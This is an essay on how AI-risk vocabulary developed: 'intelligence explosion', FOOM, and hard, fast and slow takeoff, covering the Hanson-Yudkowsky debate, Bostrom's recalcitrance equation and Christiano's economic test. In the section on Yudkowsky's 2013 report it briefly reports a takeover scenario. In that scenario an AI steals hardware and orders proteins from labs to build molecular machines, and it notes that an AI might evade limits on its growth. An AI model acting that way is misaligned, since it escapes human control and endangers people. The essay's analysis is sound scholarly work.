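Muehlhauser also retitled an academic chapter he wrote with Louie Helm. The source list for the FAQ draft lists it as "The Singularity and machine ethics", but it was published as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". The editors kept "singularity" in the title of the volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*. In another chapter of that volume, Muehlhauser and Salamon made three separate claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that such an explosion could be disastrous or hugely beneficial. They then explained what they were not claiming,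 because people associate "singularity" with several other ideas. Separating the claims added more precision than the new title did, because a reader can reject the date and still accept the rest.

The new term also replaced the old one in earlier texts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted Yudkowsky's June 2008 blog post "Optimization and the Singularity" as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". The new title fits the argument better. Yudkowsky was explaining why he distrusted graphs of progress over time. Through most of history, he argued, natural selection and then human brains had improved other things while hardly changing themselves. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own source code would change the source of the improvements, so nobody should expect it to follow the old curve. He called the opposite view "sheer Kurzweilian thinking".

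The new wording also appears in the body of the post, where Yudkowsky refers to "my Intelligence Explosion beliefs" in the last lines. The capital letters look odd for an ordinary phrase but normal for a replacement for "Singularity". The argument concerns what happens when an optimiser can improve itself, and Yudkowsky explains this without using either term.

The foreword mentions "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations", but a reader could easily miss that these include changed titles. A chapter dated 21 November 2008 is introduced as a follow-up to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a title the earlier post didn't have in 2008. Anyone who used the book to find out when Yudkowsky adopted the phrase would get the wrong answer. The editors were selective, since a footnote still cites Hanson's "Outside View of the Singularity" under its old title. The book does link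 to the original posts, and the web address of Yudkowsky's earlier post still contains the word "singularity".

### Chalmers keeps the old word

Chalmers kept "singularity" in the title of his 2010 paper and defined the word to resolve its ambiguity. He noted that people use it loosely for rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences, and strictly for a point where speed and intelligence become infinite. He chose a sense between these, an intelligence explosion of the kind Good had described. He distinguished this from a "speed explosion", in which machines get ever faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent.

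Once he had given this definition, writers could use both terms. The LessWrong summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* moves from his argument that an "intelligence explosion" could happen without any single measurable "general intelligence" to his list of obstacles to the "singularity", and a reader who knows the definition can follow the change of term.

Chalmers had therefore made the distinction the institute wanted while keeping the word "Singularity". But his definition could only help people who read it, and Muehlhauser's AI researcher had apparently stopped at "Singularity". Chalmers could expect philosophers to read past his title, partly because he was already famous. The institute couldn't expect strangers to do the same, so it had a better reason than he did to change the word.

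### What "intelligence explosion" leaves open

"Intelligence explosion" was more precise than "Singularity" in that it separated the claim about self-improvement from Kurzweil's curves. Critics have to address whether smarter minds can keep making smarter minds, because a mistake in a graph of computer prices wouldn't refute that claim.

The term is less clear about who does the improving. Good wrote of machines that design better machines. On his website, Yudkowsky credits Good with the slightly different idea of an AI that rewrites itself. In the 2007 essay, his own example was people with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces, so the explosion didn't require AI. The term also leaves open whether one project or many make the gains, so Yudkowsky needed a section on "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" in his 2013 report.

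The FAQ draft described a machine that could improve its own intelligence "faster and better than humans can". One reader asked whether this meant better than humans can improve human intelligence or better than they can improve the machine's. The second is much harder for a machine to beat, because people have improved computers far more quickly than they have improved their own brains.

Another reader objected to the idea of a machine taking over from its human designers. People had already been using computers to design computers for decades, this reader argued. The human share of the work would shrink gradually, producing a different growth curve from one in which machines reach human level and then suddenly take off.

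## From FOOM to a model of returns on investment

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued on Overcoming Bias at the end of 2008 about who would do the improving and how widely the gains would spread. They later collected the posts as a book, and people now call the exchange the AI-Foom debate. Hanson began it by asking readers to picture themselves as venture capitalists considering the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. The company would use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and carry on until it could "take over the world". Hanson asked readers what would convince them that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

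Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If any team could have pulled ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, it was Engelbart's. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the team failed to pull ahead because useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would do any better.

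Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the difference was largely "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. Engelbart's team could improve their software but had to keep using the same brains.

On 18 November Hanson wrote that he thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%.

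### Who used the word first

Hanson then posted "AI Go Foom", a summary of Yudkowsky's argument, because Yudkowsky hadn't supplied one. The 2013 book dates the post 10 November, which must be a mistake, because the post opens with a quotation from one Hanson published on 18 November. *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, part of a LessWrong series that revisited the old posts, gives the date as 19 November.

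Yudkowsky used almost the same phrase within about a day of Hanson. He called the origin of life "Life Go FOOM" in a comment under another of Hanson's posts from 19 November. He must have written the comment by the 20th, when he published a post quoting Hanson's reply to it. Neither man explained the word, and the dates alone don't show who copied whom.

Other evidence also suggests that Yudkowsky used the word first. Hanson used "Foom" as the title for a view he attributed to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on the three Singularity schools contains "goes FOOM", although the surviving copy includes later edits. *Foom*, a glossary entry by Davis and Francis (2023), also credits him, but it gives the date only as "2000s" and cites no source. Yudkowsky was probably first, but Hanson's post is the earliest use with a secure date. The word may well have existed as a sound effect before either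 of them used it.

### Four claims in one word

In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky argues that a machine can redesign itself far more thoroughly than people can, so its growth speeds up as it gets smarter. A faster-growing system eventually overtakes its rivals, however far behind it starts. With a large enough growth advantage, a single computer could go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

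That conclusion combines four claims: that the change is very fast, that it is very large, that it happens in one place, and that an AI improving itself causes it. Someone could accept any of these and reject the others. Hanson's figure of less than 1% was for a sudden, enormous change in a single AI, so it isn't clear from the number alone which part he doubted.

In his other posts, Hanson doubted locality, the claim that one project or machine would make the gains by itself. He had no objection to great speed or size, since he expected the next big transition to give the world economy a doubling time of a week to a month. In "Friendliness Factors" he listed conditions that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. A lead is larger, for example, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when information leaks between competitors. He thought leaks explained why farming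 and industry had spread their benefits more evenly than earlier innovations. Yudkowsky accepted the list once Hanson had reworded a sentence, but thought the post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He later wrote his own post on the subject, which *[SEQ RERUN] Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* dates to 3 December. Both could therefore name this part of the dispute separately while the debate was still going on.

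In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described recursive self-improvement as the biggest reason to expect FOOM, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees despite sharing 95% of their DNA, and without redesigning their own brains. An AI might make a similar jump because its engineers added one last missing part.

Nobody defined how fast a foom had to be. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* took Yudkowsky to be saying that a foom might last an hour or a day but not six months. A commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why*, another post from the debate, wrote about "a foom that took two years". In the discussion of *As a FOOM skeptic, can I ask you to show your reasoning*, another commenter insisted that it isn't a FOOM if years pass between improvements. The last two uses are compatible, since a two-year foom could consist of hundreds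 of quick improvements, but a newcomer couldn't have worked that out from the word.

It was no clearer how large a gain in ability counted as FOOM. Yudkowsky once defined FOOM as being "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and able to produce decades' worth of new technology in a short time. LessWrong readers pointed out that this describes a level of ability, which an AI might also reach slowly.

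### "Emulations Go Foom"

On 22 November, in "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson used the word for a different scenario, in which companies scan human brains and run the copies, which he called "bots", on computers. Dozens of groups would start trying when an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would be perhaps a year ahead, and its bots would be expensive. Most later cost reductions would come from many small improvements, which competitors would learn about through leaks. The leading company might make trillions of dollars but would be unlikely to take over the world.

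Hanson's story contains a feedback loop, since bots would eventually help to design better bots and computer chips. But the loop runs through a whole economy of competing firms, which then settles into a faster rate of growth. In Yudkowsky's version, one AI leaves everyone else behind. Using "foom" for both would obscure this difference, which Hanson considered the most important point.

Some readers who hadn't followed the debate didn't know what FOOM meant. In July 2011 someone who had skimmed several of the posts assumed it was an acronym and asked what the letters stood for. The person who answered said it was short for a hard-takeoff intelligence explosion, and redirected the wiki's "FOOM" entry to "intelligence explosion". A reader of *Hard Takeoff* asked the same question after finding a dictionary definition, "the sound of a muffled explosion". This reader didn't see why the explosion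 would be muffled, and another suggested that it might be harmless, like shaving foam.

### A draft for *Minds and Machines*

Some LessWrong members tried to turn the argument into an academic paper. Their unfinished draft survives on the LessWrong Wiki as *Singularity paper*. They must have written at least part of it in 2009 or later, because its reading list includes conference papers from that year. The list begins with a link to the submission guidelines of *Minds and Machines*, one of the journals Muehlhauser later recommended.

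The abstract is in academic language. The writers argue that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, and that there are strong reasons to think much greater intelligence is possible. They argue that an AI could think faster than people, spread to new hardware and undergo recursive self-improvement, so it would probably go through an "intelligence explosion" that took it far beyond the human level "on a very fast timescale". But a later section of the outline is headed "The question of FOOM".

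The abstract uses the new phrase but is no more exact than the blog posts. Its last sentence again combines speed, size, self-improvement and a single AI without distinguishing them. The three rough notes that make up the section on FOOM draw more useful distinctions. The writers meant to treat an AI's progress up to human programming ability separately from its progress afterwards. They also meant to compare the effects of better thinking with those of more hardware and of minds that can be copied and run quickly.

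The reading list has a more serious problem. It names twelve posts by Yudkowsky, nearly all from the 2008 debate, but none of Hanson's posts or academic work. A reviewer at *Minds and Machines* could have read every source listed on "the question of FOOM" without finding a detailed case against it. Journal reviewers would probably have noticed this omission before an odd word in a heading.

### Bonds, compilers and Intel

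Yudkowsky began using the language of investment before he wrote for economists. In *Hard Takeoff* he compared two ways of holding a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $10 a year, or $500 over fifty years. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds has about $11,700 by then. Yudkowsky wrote the first case as *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the rate of return and *t* is time. He wrote the second as *dy*/*dt* = *my*, which means that growth is proportional to the amount already there. Its solution is the exponential curve of compound interest.

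He thought that an AI's abilities would feed back into AI research in a similar but less orderly way, and that the process should either "peter out" or "go FOOM". A takeoff at a speed people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he saw no reason to expect that rate. He compared this to temperature, since most places in the universe are much too hot or cold for people, who find the narrow band in between normal only because they live in it.

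One commenter called this a false dichotomy, because *m* can take any value and no line separates fast from slow. The commenter said one needed to estimate *m* instead. That is right for the bond equation, but Yudkowsky didn't think a real takeoff would follow so smooth an equation. He had no better one to offer, and said he would stick to qualitative predictions.

A few days later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky responded to a reader who kept telling him that Moore's Law must already be recursive because chip engineers use computers. He proposed a test equivalent to dropping $10,000 out of the sky and seeing whether income goes up. He asked how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they couldn't copy the design. Yudkowsky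 didn't work at Intel and couldn't say, but he had changed the question from whether something is recursive to how much it gains from its own output.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* explained that recursion turns *y* = *F*(*t*) into *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*). The feedback can still come to nothing if the output is flat or bounded, and he said this was why compilers that optimise their own code don't go FOOM. A commenter replied that a process either has this form or it doesn't, so it made no sense for Yudkowsky to say that Engelbart was "not recursive enough". To make that claim, Yudkowsky needed a quantity that could be too small.

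### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky supplied a model of returns on investment in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. MIRI reprinted the report as the last chapter, about 150 pages long, of its book on the debate. In the same year, MIRI therefore used "Foom" on the book's cover and "intelligence explosion" in the report's title.

In the report, Yudkowsky identifies the main issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the issue is how much more thinking these let it do. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who had surveyed models of technological speedup in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of any that showed how an intelligence explosion could occur.

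He begins with a nuclear chain reaction, as in his 2007 essay, but this time he uses figures from a real reactor. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first controlled chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Such a reaction grows when *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron, is above 1. Fermi had the control rod pulled out six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the level would not settle. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those fourteen doublings increased the level by a factor of more than 16,000.

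Yet *k* was only 1.0006, so every 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation, and doubling took about 1,155 generations. The team had time to react because about 0.6% of the neutrons were "delayed", released only when the products of fission later decayed. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the "prompt" neutrons, which appear immediately, had alone given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and all fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

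Both cases have the same *k*. They differ only in how long a generation takes, which determines whether anyone can pull the rod back in time.

Yudkowsky stressed that Fermi understood uranium atoms. Someone who only extrapolated from the graph could have blown up part of Chicago. Nobody understands thinking as well as Fermi understood uranium, so Yudkowsky didn't expect an equally exact calculation for AI. He hoped people could at least work out whether a self-improving AI was likely to go "critical."

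He added that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. The bricks don't try to push the rod back out, whereas an AI might look for a way around anything that limited its growth. A commenter on *Recursion, Magic* had noticed a related difference in 2008, though one that could lower the returns rather than raise them. Neutrons in a pile "don't really have a choice", but office workers who become 10% more productive don't have to spend the extra time building better tools.

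### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three possibilities, each with an argument and a scenario.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In much of computer science, each equal step in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* might gain only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithm is base 10, the first return is 3. The AI then invests 1,003 and gets back 3.0013. When it adds that return and invests 1,003.0013, it gets 3.0013 again, to four decimal places. Each extra unit of work adds only about 0.0004 units to the return, so *k* is about 0.0004. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies achieve little more than one, and hiring people is cheaper.

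An "intelligence combustion" needs a *k* slightly above 1. The argument is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of clever people who reinvest what they earn, and that replacing some of them with machines wouldn't change this. With a *k* of 1.02, an investment of 100 becomes 102, then 104, then 106, and doubles after 35 rounds. If a round lasts a year, growth resembles that of an ordinary economy. AIs would do a growing share of the work and growth would gradually speed up, but each AI would contribute only a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

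The third possibility, the "intelligence explosion", needs a prompt *k* far above 1. Yudkowsky mentions 2.3 as a plausible figure for a nuclear weapon, a rate at which 100 grows past 6,000 in five rounds. He argues that better brains don't seem to get exponentially harder to make, because evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to reach *Homo erectus*. He admits in a footnote that this argument is "incredibly oversimplified". He also repeats his 2008 point that people, unlike an AI, haven't been able to rebuild their own brains. In this scenario, the first AI with sustainable returns rewrites its software and buys or steals more hardware. Later it emails DNA sequences to laboratories and uses the proteins they make to build molecular machines.

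A high *k* produces fast growth only if each round is also "prompt". If each round took a century, a *k* of 2.3 would mean growth of less than 1% a year, slower than in the combustion example. Yudkowsky's AI grows quickly because it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

He notes that people "colloquially" call this last scenario "hard takeoff" or "AI-go-FOOM". In 2008 he had allowed only two outcomes, flat or FOOM, and considered anything between them unlikely. By 2013 he had given the middle outcome its own name, argument and scenario, and it roughly matched his main opponent's position. Adding it was a bigger improvement than choosing a more respectable title.

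### What the new words made it possible to ask

Yudkowsky could now break the dispute into smaller questions. His report has separate sections on the returns from bigger brains, faster thinking and larger populations. He wanted each side to draw its curve of returns, describe the causes behind it, and state which historical observations would prove it wrong. The evidence might include human evolution, Moore's Law or the progress of chess programs. He didn't expect this method to answer every question. For example, he thought people probably can't know the date of an intelligence explosion.

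Hanson had been asking for something like this since before the debate. When he met Yudkowsky at a conference in Oxford, he suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky later wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view should produce quantitative predictions, which seemed to him "like something only an economist would try to do".

They still disagreed about which models to use. Hanson argued in *Foom Debate, Again* for collecting the many existing models of growth and seeing which past cases an AI foom most resembles. Until people had seen substantial AI self-growth, he thought, past cases should shape their view of it. Yudkowsky objected that the existing models leave out what is in dispute. Hanson's equations from 1998 describe an economy in which anyone can turn computers into workers by running copies of human brains, and they give a doubling time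 of months. They include no workers smarter than humans, and so none that could invent even smarter ones.

Yudkowsky's model was far from finished. He called *k* "metaphorical", his main arguments "informal reasoning", and his proposed method for formalizing them "tentative". He defined his key terms by pointing to examples, and his report gives no way to measure *k* for AI.

Researchers are still working on the mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the time an AI needs to complete one feedback loop has been neglected. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, growth can be faster than exponential but remain finite at every date. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor had already shown how much this interval matters. Yudkowsky had included it in his definition with the word "prompt", though the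 name "FOOM" did not suggest it.

The new vocabulary helped less with locality, because *k* does not specify whether the returns go to one machine or to thousands of firms. Yudkowsky knew this, and asked whether "an AI" or "a global population of AIs" could go critical. He also wrote "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. But his three scenarios mix the two questions again. He puts Hanson's forecast under combustion, even though an economy that doubles every month would grow hundreds of times faster than today's. It belongs there mainly because the growth is gradual and everyone shares in it. None of the scenarios has returns that are both explosive and widely spread. Yudkowsky left the comparison of local and distributed explosions to a later section of about six pages.

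## From "hard takeoff" to "fast takeoff"

"Hard takeoff", which Yudkowsky mentioned in 2013 as a colloquial name for his explosion scenario, did at least convey that the growth would be local. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines it as the expansion of an artificial general intelligence within "minutes, days, or months", with a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability. In a soft takeoff, people have a better chance of keeping control of the machine as it improves. According to the entry, Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec preferred a soft takeoff because they thought it would be safer and easier to engineer.

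"Fast", "abrupt" and "local" are three separate claims. If one company's AI improved a little more each week and was far ahead of everyone else after three months, its takeoff would be fast and local but not abrupt.

### Two posts from 2008

Two posts in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had "hard takeoff" in their titles. The earlier one, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" (22 November 2008), is credited to Carl Shulman in the contents list of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. Hanson had just argued that copies of human brains, or "bots", would spread through many competing companies. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman replied that a project with fast enough bots could copy its own engineers, and the copies would work faster than humans. The project could also invent new ways to raise money. The feedback would then stay inside one company,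 because its product would also be its research staff.

Yudkowsky's post of 2 December, *Hard Takeoff*, was about an AI that people had designed. He expected a discontinuity when the AI came to understand AI theory as human researchers do. He thought the ability to rewrite its own source code wouldn't be enough. A commenter objected that he assumed an AI would be mostly "written in the code". If an AI's abilities come mainly from what it has learned, rewriting the code may do little until the AI has learned again.

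So the term "hard takeoff" didn't specify a mechanism. One project pulls ahead in both versions, but Shulman's requires only fast copies of people who already know how to do the work, not a new theory of intelligence.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration alone. He defined a takeoff as starting when a machine roughly matches a human adult who has the usual technology and sources of information, and ending when it reaches "strong superintelligence", which is far beyond the combined ability of everyone alive.

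| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train new experts, try different approaches in turn, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use the institutions and systems they already have, but not build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Very little that they hadn't prepared in advance |

The last column shows why Bostrom chose duration. He wanted to know how much time people would have to respond, which the word "hard" doesn't specify. His categories also differ from the forum's. A three-month takeoff can be hard by the wiki's definition but is only moderate by his.

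The boundaries are rough. Chapter 4 doesn't classify a takeoff of several weeks, while chapter 5 counts it as fast. Chapter 5 also says a slow takeoff can last "many years", which is moderate by chapter 4's definition.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom then gave an equation for how quickly a machine improves:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

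Optimization power is the amount of design effort spent on making the system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so doubling it halves what the same effort achieves. Bostrom said the equation relating them is "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure them.

He also said that anyone who knew the effort and the rate of improvement could calculate the recalcitrance. No observation could therefore refute the equation, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for a 2014 LessWrong reading group on the book, calls the equation "true by definition". The substantive claims are about how optimization power and recalcitrance will change.

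Bostrom divided optimization power into the contributions of the system, the project's staff and the rest of the world. At the "crossover", the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined. The reading-group post uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

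Now suppose that a system does all the work of improving itself, and that its recalcitrance stays constant. If *I* is its intelligence and *R* its recalcitrance, its optimization power also equals *I*, and the equation becomes:

*dI*/*dt* = *I*/*R*

The solution is *I* = *I*₀*e*^(*t*/*R*), where *I*₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of *R* ln 2, or about 0.69*R*. Suppose also that strong superintelligence requires a thousandfold increase, which takes about 6.9*R*. The value of *R* then determines which of Bostrom's categories the takeoff falls into:

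| *R* | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 17 hours | 7 days | Fast |
| 100 days | 69 days | 23 months | Moderate |
| 10 years | 6.9 years | 69 years | Slow |

All three takeoffs follow a curve of the same shape and differ only in time scale. A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, unlike a hard takeoff in the wiki's sense, therefore doesn't have to be abrupt.

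Bostrom's other example shows that parts of a takeoff can be much faster than its total length suggests. In it, a system's capability doubles every 18 months while outsiders do nearly all the work, and its recalcitrance falls as it gets smarter. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The system is a thousand times more capable just before 18 months have passed, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity, though physical limits would intervene first. This counts as a moderate takeoff because it lasts a year and a half. But by the same equation, the step from 500 to 1,000 times the starting level takes only about 19 hours, far less than someone who had planned for a process lasting "months or years" would expect.

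Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, partly because recalcitrance might drop when a machine reached human level. An "overhang" of useful resources, such as cheap computers or the text on the internet, might already be available to it. He imagined a machine that understood what it read as well as a ten-year-old but read so much faster that it could master everything in the Library of Congress within weeks.

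A commenter in the reading group asked why such a machine wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Another suggested that it might not be able to read at all below some threshold, but admitted that the threshold would itself need explaining. The first commenter's doubt fits today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text long before they match people at everything.

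### One laboratory or the whole economy

The equation doesn't specify whose intelligence is growing. If a single laboratory has an *R* of one day, its AI doubles in capability every 17 hours, and the takeoff is both fast and local. If a thousand laboratories start together with identical AIs and the same *R*, their total capability also doubles every 17 hours, so the takeoff is just as fast, but it isn't local because none of them gets ahead.

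Under his diagram of a takeoff, Bostrom wrote that how much of the world economy takes part is a related but distinct question. He opened chapter 5 by separating the number of winners from the speed of the takeoff, then argued that a faster takeoff would make a single winner more likely.

The constant-*R* model partly supports him. Suppose two projects are identical except that one starts 30 days earlier. If *R* is 10 years, the leader is always less than 1% ahead. If *R* is 100 days, it is 35% ahead, and if *R* is one day, it is in theory about ten trillion times ahead. But this assumes that the second project learns nothing from the first.

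To estimate how far ahead of its rivals a leading project might be, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The second country followed the first by between one and 60 months. All six gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concluded that two projects were very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would in a slow takeoff, and that a moderate takeoff could involve either one project or several.

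Even if takeoffs overlap, there might be only one winner. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

### Hanson still doesn't get foom

Hanson reviewed the book on his blog in 2014 under the title "I Still Don't Get Foom". As in 2008, he accepted that machines might greatly speed up the world economy. But he still couldn't accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world. He complained that Bostrom "hardly mentions the issue in his 300 pages".

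For Hanson, "intelligence" is just the average of someone's ability at many mental tasks, each of which depends on many specialised modules. A project would need better versions of thousands of modules to become much better at innovation in general, and the rest of the world is already trying to build and sell them. Feedback alone doesn't give the project an advantage, because better software helps everyone with access to it write more software. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them.

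He compared the idea to how someone in the year 1000 might picture "industry" after hearing that it was coming and involved iron and coal. They might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the city square until everyone bowed down. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson's complaint about coverage isn't quite fair, since Bostrom discussed leads at length in chapter 5. He argued that an AI could keep secrets better than a company can, because its parts wouldn't have their own interests and nobody could bribe them. He also thought a follower might fall too far behind to copy the leader's work. In chapter 4 he wrote that a project might put more effort into its own system than the rest of the world did, because most outsiders would be working on something else.

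However, the historical gaps Bostrom cites are between one country's project and another's, while Hanson was asking how one project could out-innovate everyone else combined. The United States was about four years ahead of the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb, but that lead didn't make the Manhattan Project better than the rest of the world at inventing things in general. Bostrom mostly treated a single winner as a result of speed, whereas Hanson thought a single project could reach such speed only if it could already do without the rest of the world. Bostrom's six technologies don't show that a project could do so.

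A commenter in the reading group had a similar doubt about optimization power. A promising project will attract more effort, but that happens all the time without any project coming to rival the world.

In Bostrom's diagram, the lines for human ability and for the ability of civilization are flat because he defined them as fixed at roughly 2014 levels. Hanson misread the flat lines as meaning that the project wasn't sharing its innovations and that everyone else's tools were barely improving. But correcting this mistake strengthens Hanson's argument, because a machine that overtakes the civilization of 2014 may still be well behind the civilization of its own time.

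### Christiano's "slow takeoff"

In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the words new meanings in *Takeoff speeds*. He described a "fast takeoff" as a breakthrough within a small group, and contrasted it with a continuous, more widely distributed acceleration. "Fast takeoff" thus regained much of the old meaning of "hard takeoff". The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that Christiano was returning to some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

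Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He thought somebody would build very powerful AI before anyone built incredibly powerful AI, and that the very powerful AI would already change the economy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes his test for a slow takeoff. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

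This test is more exact than Bostrom's scheme, because economists already estimate world output and nobody has to decide how to measure intelligence. AI Impacts applied it to the past, using estimates of world output to check whether each doubling in *n* years had followed an earlier one that took at most 4*n* years.

But even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. World output could double between 2030 and 2034 and double again by 2035, and he would still count the takeoff as slow. Bostrom's slow takeoff would take decades at least.

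Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Christiano measures economic growth, which weaker AI could speed up before then. If weaker AI made the economy double in four years, and the first human-level machine then became superintelligent in a weekend, the takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition and fast by Bostrom's.

Conversely, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could develop slowly and still fail Christiano's test, because AI might hardly affect the economy until shortly before transforming it. For example, an economy might produce a constant 1,000 units a year without AI, while its AI sector starts at one unit and quadruples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when it goes from 1,500 to 3,000. In the four years before that, it rises only from about 1,002 to 1,500, which is less than a doubling, so the takeoff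 fails the test. Yet the AI sector grows at a constant rate, without any breakthrough.

### The campaign against "slow"

In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, asked people to stop using the term "slow takeoff". In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, he wrote that he had long taken it to mean a takeoff that took more calendar time. Christiano's views added to the confusion, because he expected both a smoother takeoff and a later arrival of powerful AI. Arnold thought the smoother path might well be quicker, because people would use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI wouldn't contribute much to AI research until near the end.

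Christiano had already made this point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Alexander goes further in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, where he writes that a slow takeoff is in some sense necessarily faster than a fast one, because the slow takeoff's curve is higher at every point. That is true if both curves reach the same level on the same date. If the fast takeoff comes ten years earlier, its curve is higher for most of those ten years.

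Arnold worried most about policymakers, who were starting to hear these words and would predictably think that "slow" meant they had plenty of time. He offered three replacements:

- **Smooth and sharp**, which he had proposed years before.
- **Soft and hard**, which had more history behind them and which people were less likely to mishear as "short".
- **Continuous and discontinuous**, which he would have accepted, but he didn't expect people to keep saying words with so many syllables.

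The second pair would bring back the forum's own word, ten years after Bostrom's book.

One LessWrong reader defended "fast" as a description of how steep a curve is, and pointed out that nobody would call a flight from Los Angeles to New York on Friday slower than a drive that started on Monday, even if the driver arrived first. Another objected that "smooth" already had another use, because people applied it to the steady improvement of chatbots, which doesn't show that the economy will change smoothly. A third suggested naming the unit of time, as in "days-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff". That would keep Bostrom's measure but drop his adjectives. It seems the hardest of these proposals to misunderstand, provided people agree on when a takeoff starts and ends.

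Writers don't all use "takeoff" for the same period. Tom Davidson, in his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated the length of takeoff in years instead of calling it fast or slow. He counted from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. But an AI that can do every cognitive task is at least at human level, so Davidson's takeoff ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Someone could therefore consistently expect Davidson's takeoff to last three years and Bostrom's to last two days.

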